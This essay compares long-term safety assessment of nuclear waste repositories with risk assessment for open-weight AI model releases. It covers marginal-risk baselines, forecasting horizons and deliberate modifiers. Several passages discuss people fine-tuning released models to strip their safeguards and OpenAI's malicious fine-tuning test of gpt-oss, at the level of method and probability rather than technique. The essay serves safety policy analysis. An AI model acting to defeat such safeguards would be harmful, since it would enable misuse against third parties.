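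The size of each step depends on the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most risk-enabling models already available. In the example, the twentieth developer would report a 5% increase against the post-AI baseline, but total risk after its release would be more than two and a half times the pre-AI level. The paper finds that developers do not consistently specify which baseline they use, so two companies could report very different numbers for the same model and both be correct.

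*Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, rejects the approach as an excuse to keep building dangerous systems. It asks readers to imagine a research laboratory that makes viruses more dangerous and has such poor security that it has a 1% chance of starting a pandemic each month, or about 11% a year. Few people would be reassured to learn that other laboratories were just as careless.

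The post also argues that, with three to ten frontier developers, the marginal risk from one should be only three to ten times lower than the total. A commenter disagreed and began a counterexample with three developers, each with an independent probability of 80%. If that is the chance that a developer causes a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.2^3 = 99.2% with three developers and 96% with two. Removing one developer therefore lowers the risk by 3.2 percentage points, about a thirty-first of the total.

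The commenter's arithmetic is right, but the example weakens the case for marginal risk as a standard for society. Each of the three developers could correctly claim to add only about 3 percentage points of risk, because the other two are so dangerous, yet together they would make a catastrophe almost certain. Marginal risk can be the right measure for one developer who cannot influence the others, but a regulator who can influence all of them needs to look at the total.

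### A fixed tolerable level

The remedy in the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* is to set a stable level of tolerable risk first and then compare marginal risk against it. Other industries normally follow this order too. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) explains that established risk management sets criteria for acceptable risk during planning, before anyone analyses the particular risks.

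If society decided to tolerate at most a doubling of the original risk, fourteen releases that each raised the risk by 5% would fit under the limit (1.05^14 ≈ 1.98). A fifteenth would exceed it, even though it was no worse than the others. Someone would therefore have to decide how to divide the total allowed increase among developers.

Tse and colleagues say that nobody has yet set out risk thresholds specific to open-weight models, and they recommend a lower threshold for dangerous capability in these models than in hosted ones. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also recommends a margin of safety, especially for open-weight releases, because almost no safeguard is reliable. It proposes setting the threshold roughly where a model adds "substantial" risk, before the risk becomes "severe".

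The objection to the boiling-frog argument is that risk can also fall. Better defences, such as faster software repair, could keep marginal risk low while models improve. In the twenty-release example, defenders would have to remove about 4.8% of the current risk between each release and the next to keep the total constant, and they would have to reduce the particular harms that are growing. According to Tse and colleagues, the outcome depends on whether defenders adapt faster than open-weight capabilities improve and reach malicious users.

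This reply is compatible with a fixed limit on harm. Developers can publish more capable models without exceeding that limit if defences improve, but not if defences stagnate. The reply would only count against a permanent limit on capability.

### Fixed limits and fixed references for waste

A repository's designers have to keep doses within 0.3 millisieverts a year, the figure in the ICRP's Publication 122. That figure does not change if a neighbouring country opens a worse repository. For unlikely events, the ICRP also uses a risk limit of about 1 in 100,000 a year, which combines the probability of the event with the harm from the dose.

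In one sense this is a marginal standard too, because the allowance of 0.3 millisieverts a year covers only what the repository adds to the natural radiation everybody receives, which averages about 2.4 millisieverts a year worldwide. But the Commission judges the addition against a fixed number. It also sets this allowance for a single source below the limit of 1 millisievert a year for all planned sources together, excluding medical treatment, so a person who lives near several facilities should still be protected from the accumulated dose. AI governance has no comparable division between what one release may add and what all releases may add together.

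Repository planners also have an ethical reason for keeping the number fixed over time. Publication 122 holds that future people should be protected at least as well as people are today, and the IAEA has long had a similar principle. If radiation from other sources became more common by the year 2400, that would not entitle today's designers to expose the people of 2400 to more. By contrast, under a post-AI baseline, people who live after the twentieth release are less protected than people who lived before the first, even though all twenty releases passed the same test.

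Repository engineers compare the hazard of waste with fixed baselines, often the uranium ore mined to make the fuel. By the usual estimate, spent fuel takes roughly 100,000 years to become no more toxic, if swallowed, than that ore. The Canadian comparison with natural uranium gives about a million years, because the answer depends on whether one compares radioactivity or toxicity and on how much uranium one uses as the baseline.

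The comparison with ore is only a supporting argument. Ore can harm people, for instance if they drink water that has been in contact with it, so waste that matches it is not automatically safe. The advantage of ore as a baseline is that burying more waste cannot make the waste look safer by comparison. The closest equivalent for a model release is the pre-AI baseline, which is also fixed but becomes harder to use with time. Geologists will still be able to measure ore in a thousand years, while researchers will increasingly have to reconstruct what people could do with the technology of 2023.

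### Exchanging the standards

A comparative standard would be far too lenient for a repository. The waste exists whether or not anyone builds the repository, and without one it stays in stores near the surface that people have to guard and repair. Over 100,000 years that alternative is probably terrible. Even a repository with leaking canisters would reduce the expected harm, so its marginal risk would be negative and it would pass. The comparison is still useful for deciding whether to bury the waste or keep waiting, but it cannot establish that a particular design is good enough.

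An absolute standard for releases would stop the accumulation, and the order in which developers published would no longer matter. It need not obstruct the many models that are too weak to be dangerous, since they would pass without any comparison. For capable models it has several costs:

- It would forbid a release even when an equally harmful model is already on thousands of computers. The refusal would protect hardly anyone, and people would lose the benefits of the new model.
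- Developers would have to estimate total harm, which is harder than estimating a difference. Repository analysts calculate a dose from a known inventory in a particular rock. Nobody has a comparable inventory of the people who will modify a model.
- A single developer that adopted the standard alone would mostly send users to its competitors. A national dose limit works better, because one regulator controls every repository in the country and waste does not compete for customers.
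- A model could pass on the day of release and exceed the limit later, because its reachable capability can rise and the developer cannot take the weights back.

The first drawback is the best reason to keep some role for marginal risk. A regulator could set an absolute limit on what any release may enable, with an exception for a model that duplicates one already available without safeguards. The exception would have to be narrow. Matching a closed model with working safeguards would not qualify, and neither would matching a model that a competitor is only expected to publish. Even then, once one developer broke the limit, others could use the exception to release equivalent models, so the rule would depend on preventing that first release.

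## Slow rock and a fast ecosystem: how far ahead each can be predicted

A fixed limit on the harm from a model release, like the dose limit for a repository, is meaningful only if someone can estimate the harm over the years it covers. Repository engineers try to estimate harm over a million years by predicting the parts of the system that change slowly and agreeing on conventions for the parts that don't. A developer could use the same method if something that protects people from a released model also changed slowly.

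### What geologists can predict, and for how long

The Nuclear Energy Agency ranks the parts of a repository system by how far ahead anyone can predict them. Its chart marks only 100, 10,000 and 1,000,000 years, so the ranking shows orders of magnitude.

| Part of the system | What changes it | How far ahead people can predict it |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered barriers and host rock | Slow geological change, rare events | A million years or more at many chosen sites |
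| Groundwater | Climate, ecology, some human activity | Less far; major climate change is likely after about 10,000 years |
| Surface environment | The same influences, more strongly, and human habits | Less far again |
| How people come into contact with the waste | Individual habits | A few decades to a few hundred years at most |

Geologists trust the rock because they can study its past. At some sites the record shows tens to hundreds of millions of years of stability, so a projection of one million years extends it by a tenth or less. The rock may also remain stable long after the period for which geologists can confidently predict its stability.

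The safety assessments that the agency compared in 2009 modelled periods from 10,000 to 100 million years. The shortest was in the compliance calculation for Yucca Mountain, a proposed repository in Nevada. Belgium and Japan modelled 100 million years, although the Belgian report described everything after the first 100,000 as highly illustrative. The Swiss modelled ten million years and shaded their chart after one million to warn readers that the geological assumptions no longer had good support. Most of the others stopped at a million years, which the agency thought was becoming the common choice.

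Assessors run calculations far into the future without claiming to predict conditions that far ahead. They do this partly because good containment delays the release of radioactive material, so a model that stops early could miss the highest dose.

### From a long list to a few scenarios

Assessors start with features, events and processes. A fracture in the rock is a feature, an earthquake is an event and corrosion is a process. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *International Features, Events and Processes (IFEP) List for the Deep Geological Disposal* (2019) has 268 entries, counting its group headings. They cover the waste package, the repository, the rock and the surface, with a separate group for external factors such as climate. The 2024 edition updated the list after a check against a Swedish catalogue.

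RWM, the organisation that planned Britain's repository, describes how to get from such a list to a number:

1. Assessors decide which entries matter for the waste, the design and the site. National organisations often keep their own lists and match them to the international one to show that they have left nothing out.
2. They describe a base scenario, which is how they expect the repository to evolve.
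3. They add variant scenarios for disruptions that may or may not happen, such as somebody drilling into the site.
4. They turn each scenario into a conceptual model, a set of assumptions about shapes, starting conditions and processes, and then into equations and computer code.
5. They run the code many times, drawing uncertain values at random from probability distributions, and compare the result with the regulators' guidance level. In Britain this is a risk of one in a million a year for a person representative of those at greatest risk.

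One entry on the list is human influence on the climate. Greenhouse gases can change rainfall, and more rain can push fresh, oxygen-bearing water deeper into the ground. This could change the chemistry around the repository and how fast radioactive atoms move. An assessor who traces these effects knows which numbers in the groundwater model to vary.

Suppose the code runs n times and r_i(t) is the risk in year t of run i. RWM averages the runs for each year and then takes the highest average:

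peak risk = max over t of (1/n) Σ r_i(t)

Averaging the runs before taking the peak can make a repository look safer when the timing of a release is uncertain. If two runs each peak at two in a million, but in different years, their average may never exceed one in a million. RWM says it could also show the spread of peaks from individual runs, which would reveal the problem.

RWM also lists five ways to deal with an uncertainty. Assessors can show that it makes no difference to safety, give it a probability distribution, or calculate a bounding case. They can also rule out an event, either because it is too unlikely or because, like a large meteorite strike, it would do far more damage than the disturbed repository would. The fifth way is to agree on a stylised assumption, which is a simplification that assessors use even though they can't show it to be true.

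### Agreeing on what nobody can know

The usual example is the reference biosphere, an agreed description of the surface and the people living there, including what they eat and where they get their water. An international project made this a practical method by constructing a series of example biospheres, reported in the IAEA's *"Reference Biospheres" for Solid Radioactive Waste Disposal* (2003).

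American regulators apply the same approach to society as a whole. The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in New Mexico is a working repository for waste from the weapons programme. Under section 194.25 of title 40 of the federal regulations, its assessors must assume that "characteristics of the future remain what they are" at the time of the application, according to *Recertification CARD No. 25*, a review document by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The exceptions are groundwater, geology and climate, for which the Department of Energy must document the effects of possible changes. The EPA says the rule is meant to avoid "unverifiable and unbounded speculation" about future society.

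The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule for Yucca Mountain, *§ 63.305 Required characteristics of the reference biosphere*, tells the Department of Energy not to project changes in society or human biology, or increases or decreases in human knowledge or technology. The matching EPA rule, *§ 197.15 How must DOE take into account the changes*, also requires the department to vary geology, hydrology and climate, using "cautious, but reasonable assumptions".

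### Why assessors may assume something false

Nobody believes that society will stay the same for 10,000 years, so the assumption needs a good excuse. Let F_j(t) be the amount of radioactive substance j that reaches the surface in year t, and let B_j be the dose that one unit of it causes in the reference biosphere. In its simplest form, the calculated dose is

D(t) = Σ_j B_j × F_j(t)

Assessors have to predict F, which depends largely on the canister, clay and rock, but they only have to agree on B, which depends on diet, farming and drinking water. For example, if people in the year 50,000 grow all their food in sealed greenhouses, B will change but the copper canister will corrode at the same rate.

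The Nuclear Energy Agency justifies the convention on the grounds that the biosphere has no safety function and isn't part of the disposal system. The calculation uses the biosphere only to convert a release into a dose that a regulator can compare with a limit. Official fuel consumption tests for cars work similarly, since a standard test drive can show which car uses less fuel even if it doesn't match anyone's commute. The ICRP therefore warns against reading these long-term doses as predictions of harm to health.

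If one repository design releases half as much of every substance as another, its calculated dose is half as high whatever people eat. If the designs release different substances, the diet chosen as the convention can affect which one has the lower calculated dose. The agency advises care in comparing doses from different countries, whose assumptions vary.

The separation between B and F is also incomplete. Climate affects both farming and groundwater, which is a good reason for the American rules to exempt it from the freeze. Freezing technology is harder to defend, because future technology could affect the rock if people drill into it. The agency's list offers some reassurance, because better technology would presumably help future surveyors notice a forgotten repository before anyone drilled, and it might help doctors treat cancers caused by a leak. Assuming no progress is therefore mildly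 pessimistic, as long as people don't lose the technology they have.

Some regulators rely less on conventional assumptions about the biosphere as the calculation moves further into the future. Under the Finnish rules that the agency describes, operators estimate doses for the first several thousand years. Beyond about 10,000 years, when ice sheets may cover the site, they must instead keep the flow of each radioactive substance out of the rock below a set limit. These limits apply where the substances leave the rock, which is the edge of the predictable part of the system. They still depend partly on assumptions about the biosphere, because the regulator used biosphere models to help set them.

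### What surrounds released weights

A developer could start from the international list. Its "future human actions" subgroup has entries for social and institutional developments, technological developments, and knowledge and motivation, all of which apply to a release. But it is one of twenty subgroups, most of which concern waste, packaging, rock, water and the movement of radioactive atoms. Nearly every entry in a list for released weights would be a human action.

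Derivative models, which people make by changing released weights, are the most direct example. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. They also report that OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b is downloaded from Hugging Face over 3 million times a month, though this is not a count of users, since one automated system may download the same file many times.

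Neither figure measures growth, and better ones are hard to get. People often modify and redistribute an open model several times, in more than one country, and Casper and colleagues describe its spread and use as difficult to track. Geologists can at least drill into the rock and examine it, whereas someone forecasting the number of dangerous derivatives would not know how many exist today.

The rest of a released model's surroundings change quickly too. GLM-5's performance jumped with a new harness, and Kimi K2.5 came out eight weeks after DeepSeek-V3.2. Hardware determines who can run a model. Small models trailed the frontier by a year or less in 2025, so an ability that needs a data centre one year may run on a gaming computer the next.

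### How far ahead has anyone been right?

Forecasts of the ecosystem's general direction have been reasonably accurate. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues warned that many different people could find cheap improvements to trained models, and three years later people are still finding them. But no one could have used their review to predict that GLM-5 would gain 40 points from a new harness while Gemma 4 12B would gain almost nothing.

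A judgement can also go out of date without having been wrong, as Kapoor and colleagues' 2024 assessment of cyber risk did. A safety argument that assumed conditions would stay as they were in 2024 would have needed rewriting in under three years.

People disagree even about how far open models trail the frontier today. Casper and colleagues cite estimates of 6 to 12 months, while Epoch AI's general index gives three or four months. The two figures come from different measures, so the disagreement doesn't show that anybody's forecast failed, but someone who extrapolates from one of them could be wrong by a factor of two or more at the start.

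The evidence is thin, because none of these examples is a dated forecast that somebody later scored. It suggests that broad trends may hold for a few years and that specific numbers are doubtful more than a few months ahead. The geological comparison gives a similar answer. Modern open language models have a record of only a few years, and a tenth of three years is about four months. But geology has no rule that forecasts hold for a tenth of the record's length, and a trend in AI can break at any time.

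Developers have one advantage over geologists, who will never learn whether a forecast for the year 100,000 was right. A developer could publish dated forecasts with each release and score them within a year. After several releases, it would have some idea of how far ahead its forecasts are accurate.

### Is there any rock beneath the weights?

A repository sits in predictable rock beneath unpredictable human activity. The future of released weights depends almost entirely on human activity, though a few things about a release stay fixed.

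A released weight file is more predictable than granite because it can be copied exactly. But the weights are the source of the hazard, so they correspond to the waste, and knowing exactly what the waste is doesn't keep it contained.

Some physical requirements are also fixed. A model with 100 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, needs 200 gigabytes of memory, which is an obstacle for people who can't afford it. But memory may get cheaper, and programmers can shrink the file by storing each weight less precisely, so the size of the obstacle depends on technology and prices.

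Missing knowledge is the closest equivalent in a released model to a repository's rock, because the gap doesn't close by itself. Casper and colleagues report that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Filtering whole fields of science out of the pretraining data seems to give more durable protection than filtering for simpler tendencies, such as toxicity. They also warn that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. A developer can measure how hard it is to close the gap today, but how hard it will be in the future depends on what other people invent and publish.

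Some kinds of harm need more than software. Making a biological weapon, for example, also takes materials and a laboratory, which may change more slowly than AI tools do. This gives real protection against some misuse, but the developer doesn't control it, and it does nothing against misuse that takes place entirely on a computer.

Released weights therefore have some fixed properties, but hardly any fixed barrier. The equation for the repository shows why this matters. Assessors can freeze B because it doesn't appear in F. Written in the same crude way, the harm from released weights w would be

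H(t) = U(t) × C(w, t)

where U(t) is how much harm people do with a given capability, and C(w, t) is the reachable capability of those weights at time t. New tools and training methods enter C directly. Someone who freezes the technology of the surrounding world has also frozen the quantity they were supposed to predict.

### Borrowing the method without the rock

Lists and scenarios can still be used despite this, because they only require people to think through what might happen. A list for a release would include cheaper hardware, new training methods, other models that people could combine with the released one, changes in the law and better defences. The Nuclear Energy Agency published its first list in 2000 and an interim second version in 2015, by which time many waste organisations had complained that the first was out of date. A list for AI would need revising much more often.

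The base scenario for a release should also include the removal of safeguards, because thousands of models with disabled safeguards already exist. For a repository, damage by people is normally a variant scenario. Averaging many computer runs is less promising, because RWM chooses its probability distributions using measurements and expert judgement, while a developer would have to rely on judgement for almost everything. The developer would do better to describe each scenario and its consequences separately than to combine them into a single risk.

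The assumption that present-day conditions will persist probably can't be carried over from repositories to model weights. Assuming constant technology is mildly pessimistic for most of a repository assessment, but it is optimistic for weights, because the tools used with them are improving. Suppose a malicious user can afford ten independent attempts at a task, each with a 1% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 10%. If the price of computation then halved every year, a rate chosen only for illustration, the same budget would buy 160 attempts after four years. The chance of at least one success would then be about 80%, but an assessment that assumed constant prices would still put it at about 10%.

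Assessing models with a fixed set of tools could even rank two of them in the wrong order, because the model that looks weaker with today's harness may gain much more from the next harness.

A forward-looking convention might work better. Assessors can model life at a repository site after the climate has changed by using communities that live in such a climate today. Similarly, a developer could test its weights with the best tools available anywhere, including those for closed models, even if few people who download the weights have them yet. This would account for some of the next few months' progress, and a safety margin could cover a little more. A regulator or another outside body should choose the tools and the margin, so that developers can't pick the ones that make their models look safe.

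The practice of stating how far ahead predictions hold carries over most easily. British regulators, in guidance that RWM quotes, advise against quantitative projections so far ahead that the results "lose any meaning", and RWM limits its probabilistic analysis to no more than a few hundred thousand years. An AI developer could likewise give a date after which its safety argument no longer applies. But by the end of the period a repository calculation covers, most of the radioactivity has decayed and what remains should still be deep underground. When the safety argument for a model release expires after some months, the weights are as capable as they were at release, and anyone who downloaded them still has them.

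## Accidental intruders and deliberate modifiers

Forecasting the harm from released weights mostly means forecasting what people will decide to do with them. Repository engineers also have to consider other people's decisions, but they narrow the problem by usually assuming that the intruder is a driller who is looking for water or minerals and doesn't know about the waste below. Someone who strips the safeguards from a model, by contrast, knows what they have downloaded and sought it out.

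### What counts as an accident

Intrusion into a repository is inadvertent if the intruders don't know what it holds, and deliberate if they do. SKB's *Handling of future human actions, PSAR version* (2023) calls an action inadvertent if people carry it out without knowledge of the repository or its nature, including its location, its purpose and the consequences of the action. SKB wrote this for SFR, a repository for low- and intermediate-level waste in the rock beneath the Baltic Sea at Forsmark.

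The British Health Protection Agency (2012), advising Scotland's environmental regulator, counted people as inadvertent intruders if they knew that a facility was there but not what it was for. Someone who finds a sealed tunnel and deliberately digs into it out of curiosity, without knowing its purpose, is therefore an accidental intruder.

The IAEA's HIDRA project, which began in 2013 and involved more than 20 countries, studied how safety cases should treat human intrusion. Seitz, Kumano and colleagues (2016) report in *Role of Human Intrusion in Decision-Making for Radioactive Waste Disposal* that one working group discussed when a driller should realise that he has hit something unusual and find out what it is. A driller who finds out and keeps drilling presumably changes from an accidental intruder to a deliberate one.

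Specialists use "deliberate" and "inadvertent" differently. Minon (2026), in *Implementation of the ICRP Recommendations for Surface and Near Surface Disposal*, lists avoiding places with minerals or water as a protection against "deliberate human intrusion". Wuest, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *Considerations of Future Human Actions for a Deep Geological Repository in Switzerland*, cite the lack of resources at the Swiss site as a reason inadvertent intrusion is unlikely. Both probably mean the same kind of intruder, a prospector who digs on purpose but does not know about the waste.

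### The people who modify weights

Fine-tuning, like drilling, is deliberate, but it can damage a safeguard by accident. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* that chat models complied with more harmful requests after training on ordinary, harmless examples. A small company that adapts a released model to its customer service records could weaken the model's safeguards in this way without noticing. Such a company is the closest counterpart to the driller, because it knows what it is modifying but not what its changes do to the model.

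Other modifiers remove safeguards knowingly, for different reasons. Researchers do it to test how strong the safeguards are. Hobbyists do it because they find a model's refusals annoying, and some publish the result. Criminals may want help with a particular fraud or break-in. A professional team, perhaps working for a government, may have its own training data and a large computing budget.

Only some people who modify models want to hurt anyone. A hobbyist may publish an unrestricted model without meaning any harm, but a criminal can then download it without having to modify anything. The repository definitions classify intruders by what they know, which is enough if the main concern is whether intruders can protect themselves. Judging a model release also requires considering what modifiers want and whether they share their work.

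### What the safety cases leave out

ICRP Publication 122 dismisses the deliberate intruder in a couple of sentences. In the 2011 consultation draft, Weiss and colleagues define this intruder as someone who knows the nature of the facility, and they say that protecting such a person is not the current generation's responsibility. The ICRP kept the exclusion in the final text.

The more practical documents also leave out deliberate acts. The HIDRA project did not address deliberate acts that disrupt a repository, according to Seitz and colleagues. SKB addresses only inadvertent actions at SFR. Its list of 17 human factors includes bombing and explosions above the repository, but under its definition a bombing would count only if those responsible did not know about the waste.

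Even accidental intrusion has a limited role in the safety case for a deep repository. Weiss and colleagues put it outside the design basis, the range of events a facility is designed to withstand, and do not apply the limit of 0.3 millisieverts a year to it. Seitz and colleagues describe it as generally secondary to improving the design, because depth already protects against most human activity.

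Shallow facilities are different because somebody digging a basement might reach the waste. The ICRP published separate recommendations for them, Publication 159, in January 2026. Minon, a member of the group that wrote it, says that designers should include accidental intrusion in the design basis and that it is prudent to assume it will happen.

### Can a designer disown the deliberate intruder?

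The ICRP gives its reason so briefly that one has to reconstruct the argument. It seems to need these premises:

1. The intruder knows the danger.
2. The intruder makes the choice and bears the consequences.
3. Today's designers cannot answer for what somebody else knowingly decides to do, perhaps centuries from now.

This argument is fairly convincing for the intruder's own dose. If a miner in the year 2600 read the warnings, believed them and dug anyway, it would be strange to call that a failure of the design. A later society might also have good reasons to reopen a repository, such as using the spent fuel, and it would presumably know how to protect its workers.

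The argument is much weaker if the miner brings up waste and contaminates a town's water. The first premise is still true of the miner, but the townspeople may know nothing about it. The second premise is false, since they bear consequences they did not choose.

The third premise has a different problem, because unpredictability cannot justify treating deliberate and accidental acts differently. Nobody can predict what people will do in 2600, and that includes whether they will drill into a repository by accident. Weiss and colleagues say there is no scientific basis for predicting the nature or probability of future human actions, yet they still ask designers to examine accidental intrusion. The premise is left with the moral claim that one person's knowing choice relieves others of responsibility, which is hard to accept when a third person gets hurt.

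Taken literally, the ICRP's sentence means only that designers have no duty to protect the intruder. That exemption does not extend to the intruder's victims, although leaving out the whole subject leaves them out too.

Assessors of accidental intrusion already consider intruders and bystanders separately. Minon gives a reference level of 1 to 20 millisieverts a year for intrusion into shallow facilities, and the ICRP recommends the lower end of that range when the effects reach people off the site. A reference level is a dose that guides designers, rather than a strict limit. Because of the regulatory framework, the Swiss assessment by Wuest and colleagues excludes the drilling team's exposure and estimates the borehole's effects on the surrounding region. An assessor could likewise disregard the dose to a deliberate intruder and calculate everyone else's.

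A better defence of the omission is that a deep repository makes a poor target. Someone who wanted to poison a town would have to dig through hundreds of metres of rock to reach material that is dangerous to handle, and easier methods exist. This defence does not apply to released weights, which anyone can download in minutes and handle without harm.

The three premises hold even less well for released weights. Many modifiers know what they are doing, but the victims are usually other people, such as the person in a fake sexual image or the company whose computers are hacked. The developer also doesn't need to predict the distant future. Modifiers have already fine-tuned thousands of open models to disable their safeguards, so the developer can safely expect them to do the same to the next one, probably while the people who released it still work at the company.

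We do not usually blame toolmakers for crimes committed with their tools. A company that sells kitchen knives knows that a few buyers will stab somebody, and hardly anyone thinks it should stop selling them. That seems right, but for different reasons from the ICRP's. People accept knives because they are useful, because a single knife can only do so much damage, and because a murderer could easily find another weapon. A developer can make the same kind of argument about a model, but it needs evidence about the benefits, the possible scale of harm and the marginal risk, and cannot rely only on the crime being somebody else's choice.

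### Drilling as a random event

A driller who does not know about the repository does not aim at the canisters. The designer can therefore treat the borehole's location as random, which makes a simple calculation possible.

Let λ be the number of deep boreholes per square kilometre per year, A the area of the target in square kilometres and t the number of years. The expected number of hits is λAt. Now divide the period into n short intervals, each with a chance of λAt/n of containing a hit. The chance of no hit in any of them is (1 − λAt/n)^n, which approaches exp(−λAt) as the intervals get shorter. The chance of at least one hit is therefore

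P = 1 − exp(−λAt)

The disposal hole that Posiva drilled at Onkalo is 1.75 metres across, so it covers about 2.4 square metres. Suppose, for illustration, that a repository has 3,000 such holes and that people drill one deep borehole per square kilometre every 1,000 years. The disposal holes would cover a total of 0.0072 square kilometres, so over 10,000 years the expected number of hits is 0.072 and the probability of at least one is about 7%.

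If the repository covers 2 square kilometres, the same drilling rate gives 20 expected boreholes within its boundaries. Somebody would almost certainly drill through the repository area but would probably miss every canister. This is what Wuest and colleagues mean by calling the canisters very small targets. Designers can also reduce λ by choosing a site with nothing worth drilling for. At a tenth of the drilling rate, the chance of hitting a canister falls to about 0.7%.

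Experts disagree about whether a safety case should use estimates of the probability of intrusion. The ICRP considers it inappropriate to include that probability in a calculation that will be compared with a dose or risk limit, because nobody can know the rate. American regulators took the other view for the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant. Under Section 194.33 of the federal rules, assessors must treat drilling as random in time and place, at a rate based on the previous 100 years of drilling in the surrounding basin. This assumes that people will keep drilling at that rate for thousands of years after the local oil and gas have probably run out.

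For the early period, most assessors set the intrusion rate close to zero because people should still remember the site. In its 2011 draft, the ICRP called the probability of intrusion under oversight "effectively zero", but in the final text it assumed only that the probability is extremely low.

### People who choose their target

Suppose that 200 groups try to remove a safeguard from a released model, and that each has an independent 2% chance of succeeding. The chance that at least one succeeds is

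1 − (1 − 0.02)^200 ≈ 98%

A test before release could easily mislead a developer. If the developer hired one equally skilled group to test the safeguard, the group would have a 98% chance of failing to remove it. The safeguard would then look sound, even though there would also be a 98% chance that somebody removed it after release.

Mathematically, this is almost the same as the drilling formula. The expected number of successes is 200 × 0.02 = 4, and for four expected hits the drilling formula gives 1 − exp(−4), which is also about 98%. The important differences are what determines the expected number and what happens after the first success.

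A repository designer can reduce the expected number of drilling hits by making the canisters small and burying them where people have little reason to drill. More capable models attract more modifiers, so the releases with the highest intrinsic hazard will probably also have the most people trying to defeat their safeguards. A modifier who fails can try again with a different method, while a driller who misses a canister doesn't know it was there.

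Knowledge also has opposite effects on the two groups. According to Seitz and colleagues, the most effective ways to deter accidental intrusion are to bury the waste deep and to keep people informed about the facility. A marker describing the buried waste should stop an ordinary driller. A developer's warning that further training can weaken a model's safeguards might similarly help the company with the customer service records. But a report that a model is unusually good at finding security flaws could attract the people the developer wanted to keep away.

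The first success also matters far more for weights. If a driller hits one canister in the example, the other 2,999 remain intact and people in other regions are unaffected. But every copy of a model is the same, so a method that removes the safeguard from one copy works on all of them. If just one of the 200 groups succeeds, it can publish the derivative model without explaining its method, and people who could never have removed the safeguard themselves can download it.

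The 98% depends on several assumptions, and some of them are doubtful.

- **The groups' chances are independent.** They might all depend on a flaw that either exists or does not. If there is a 50% chance of a flaw that gives each group a 4% chance, and no group can succeed otherwise, each group's overall chance is still 2%. But the chance that at least one succeeds falls from 98% to about 50%.
- **There are 200 capable groups.** Nobody keeps a count. With ten groups, the chance of at least one success is 18%.
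- **Somebody publishes the result.** If only one in ten successful groups did so, the chance of a published derivative would be about 33%. A criminal group might prefer to keep its model private, in which case the harm would be limited to what that group does with it.
- **Groups do not learn from one another.** They often do, because researchers and hobbyists publish methods, and this makes a success more likely than the formula suggests.

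Two per cent is also a generous figure for present safeguards, which modifiers can often remove. The calculation is more relevant to the stronger safeguards that developers hope to build. If most experts failed to remove such a safeguard, that would not be reassuring, as it would be for a lock on a single building, because everyone in the world can attack the safeguard at once.

### Plutonium, the exception underground

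Nuclear planners do worry about one kind of deliberate intruder, a state that digs up spent fuel to separate out its plutonium for nuclear weapons. For this reason, people sometimes call a spent fuel repository a future plutonium mine.

At first, the fuel's radiation protects it from theft. Most of that radiation fades within 500 years, but more than 98% of the plutonium-239 remains after that time. Decay makes the waste less dangerous to someone who stumbles on it, but it also makes the plutonium easier to steal.

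For this reason, international safeguards inspections, which check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons, are meant to continue for spent fuel after a repository closes. The ICRP mentions surveillance under safeguards among the measures that make intrusion less likely, along with land-use restrictions, archives and site markers.

This fits badly with passive safety. After a few centuries, the radiation largely stops deterring thieves, and a safety case may no longer rely on records and markers. Protection against a plutonium thief then depends partly on inspectors who, under the safety case's assumptions, may no longer exist. Passive safety was designed for accidents and neglect, and the nuclear field adds active control for spent fuel because it does not fully trust depth alone to stop a determined state.

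How much this matters is debatable. A state that wanted plutonium could build a reactor or take spent fuel from a surface store instead, and it would have trouble hiding a mine hundreds of metres deep. This marginal risk argument seems persuasive as long as those alternatives exist. It is less reassuring for the year 3000, because nobody knows whether there will be reactors or surface stores then.

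A plutonium thief resembles a malicious modifier more than a driller does, because the thief knows what is there and wants it. But the thief has to excavate rock, which other governments may notice, and gets a fixed amount of material that nobody can copy. Modifiers can work unseen on their own computers and can give away copies of the modified model while keeping their own.

### Assuming the break-in has happened

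Since the ICRP rejects the probabilities, it recommends that assessors agree on a stylised intrusion, assume that it happens and calculate the consequences. HIDRA's general method starts with the regulations, the facility and the site. Assessors then select a typical event such as drilling or excavation, adapt it to local equipment and practices, and trace how people might come into contact with the waste. If the result is bad, the designers consider protective measures and repeat the steps.

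To apply such a test to SFR, SKB had to make an exception to the usual assumption that present-day conditions continue. Under that assumption, people would still know where SFR is, so nobody could break in by accident. SKB therefore assumed that people might forget the repository from 300 years after closure.

It then calculated doses for several stylised break-ins. These are the highest doses it found in each case:

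| What happens | Highest dose (millisieverts) |
|---|---|
| A drilling crew brings up a one-metre core of waste | 0.014 |
| A builder works for a year on a landfill containing the drilling debris | 0.022 |
| Someone grows vegetables on a similar landfill | 0.0036 a year |
| A household drinks from a well drilled into a waste vault | 1.3 a year |

SKB takes the year 3000 as the earliest time that anyone could drill a well at the Forsmark repository. The land there is slowly emerging from the sea, and SKB estimates that about three quarters of the repository's footprint will be dry by then.

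SKB compared the results with IAEA criteria. For doses below 1 millisievert a year, designers do not need to do more to prevent intrusion or limit its effects. For doses between 1 and 20, they should make reasonable efforts to do so while developing the facility. The dose from the well falls just inside that range, and SKB argues that it has already made the effort by putting the waste deep in rock.

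SKB also calculated the effect of nearby disturbances that never touch the waste. If a new reservoir made groundwater flow through the repository ten times faster, the highest dose would rise from 0.0056 to 0.019 millisieverts a year, which is still very low.

These figures don't measure how likely the events are, and SKB does not claim that its scenarios cover every possibility. The figures also come from low- and intermediate-level waste. Spent fuel could give an intruder a far higher dose, which Weiss and colleagues accept as an unavoidable consequence of concentrating waste instead of diluting it. The test is still useful because it lets a designer estimate how bad the consequences would be if the main protection failed, without knowing anything about drilling in the year 3000.

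### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI applied much the same idea in 2025, apparently without taking it from work on repositories. Before releasing its gpt-oss models, it assumed that somebody would remove the safeguards and then try to make the models as dangerous as possible. Its researchers did this themselves and measured the result. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this method malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

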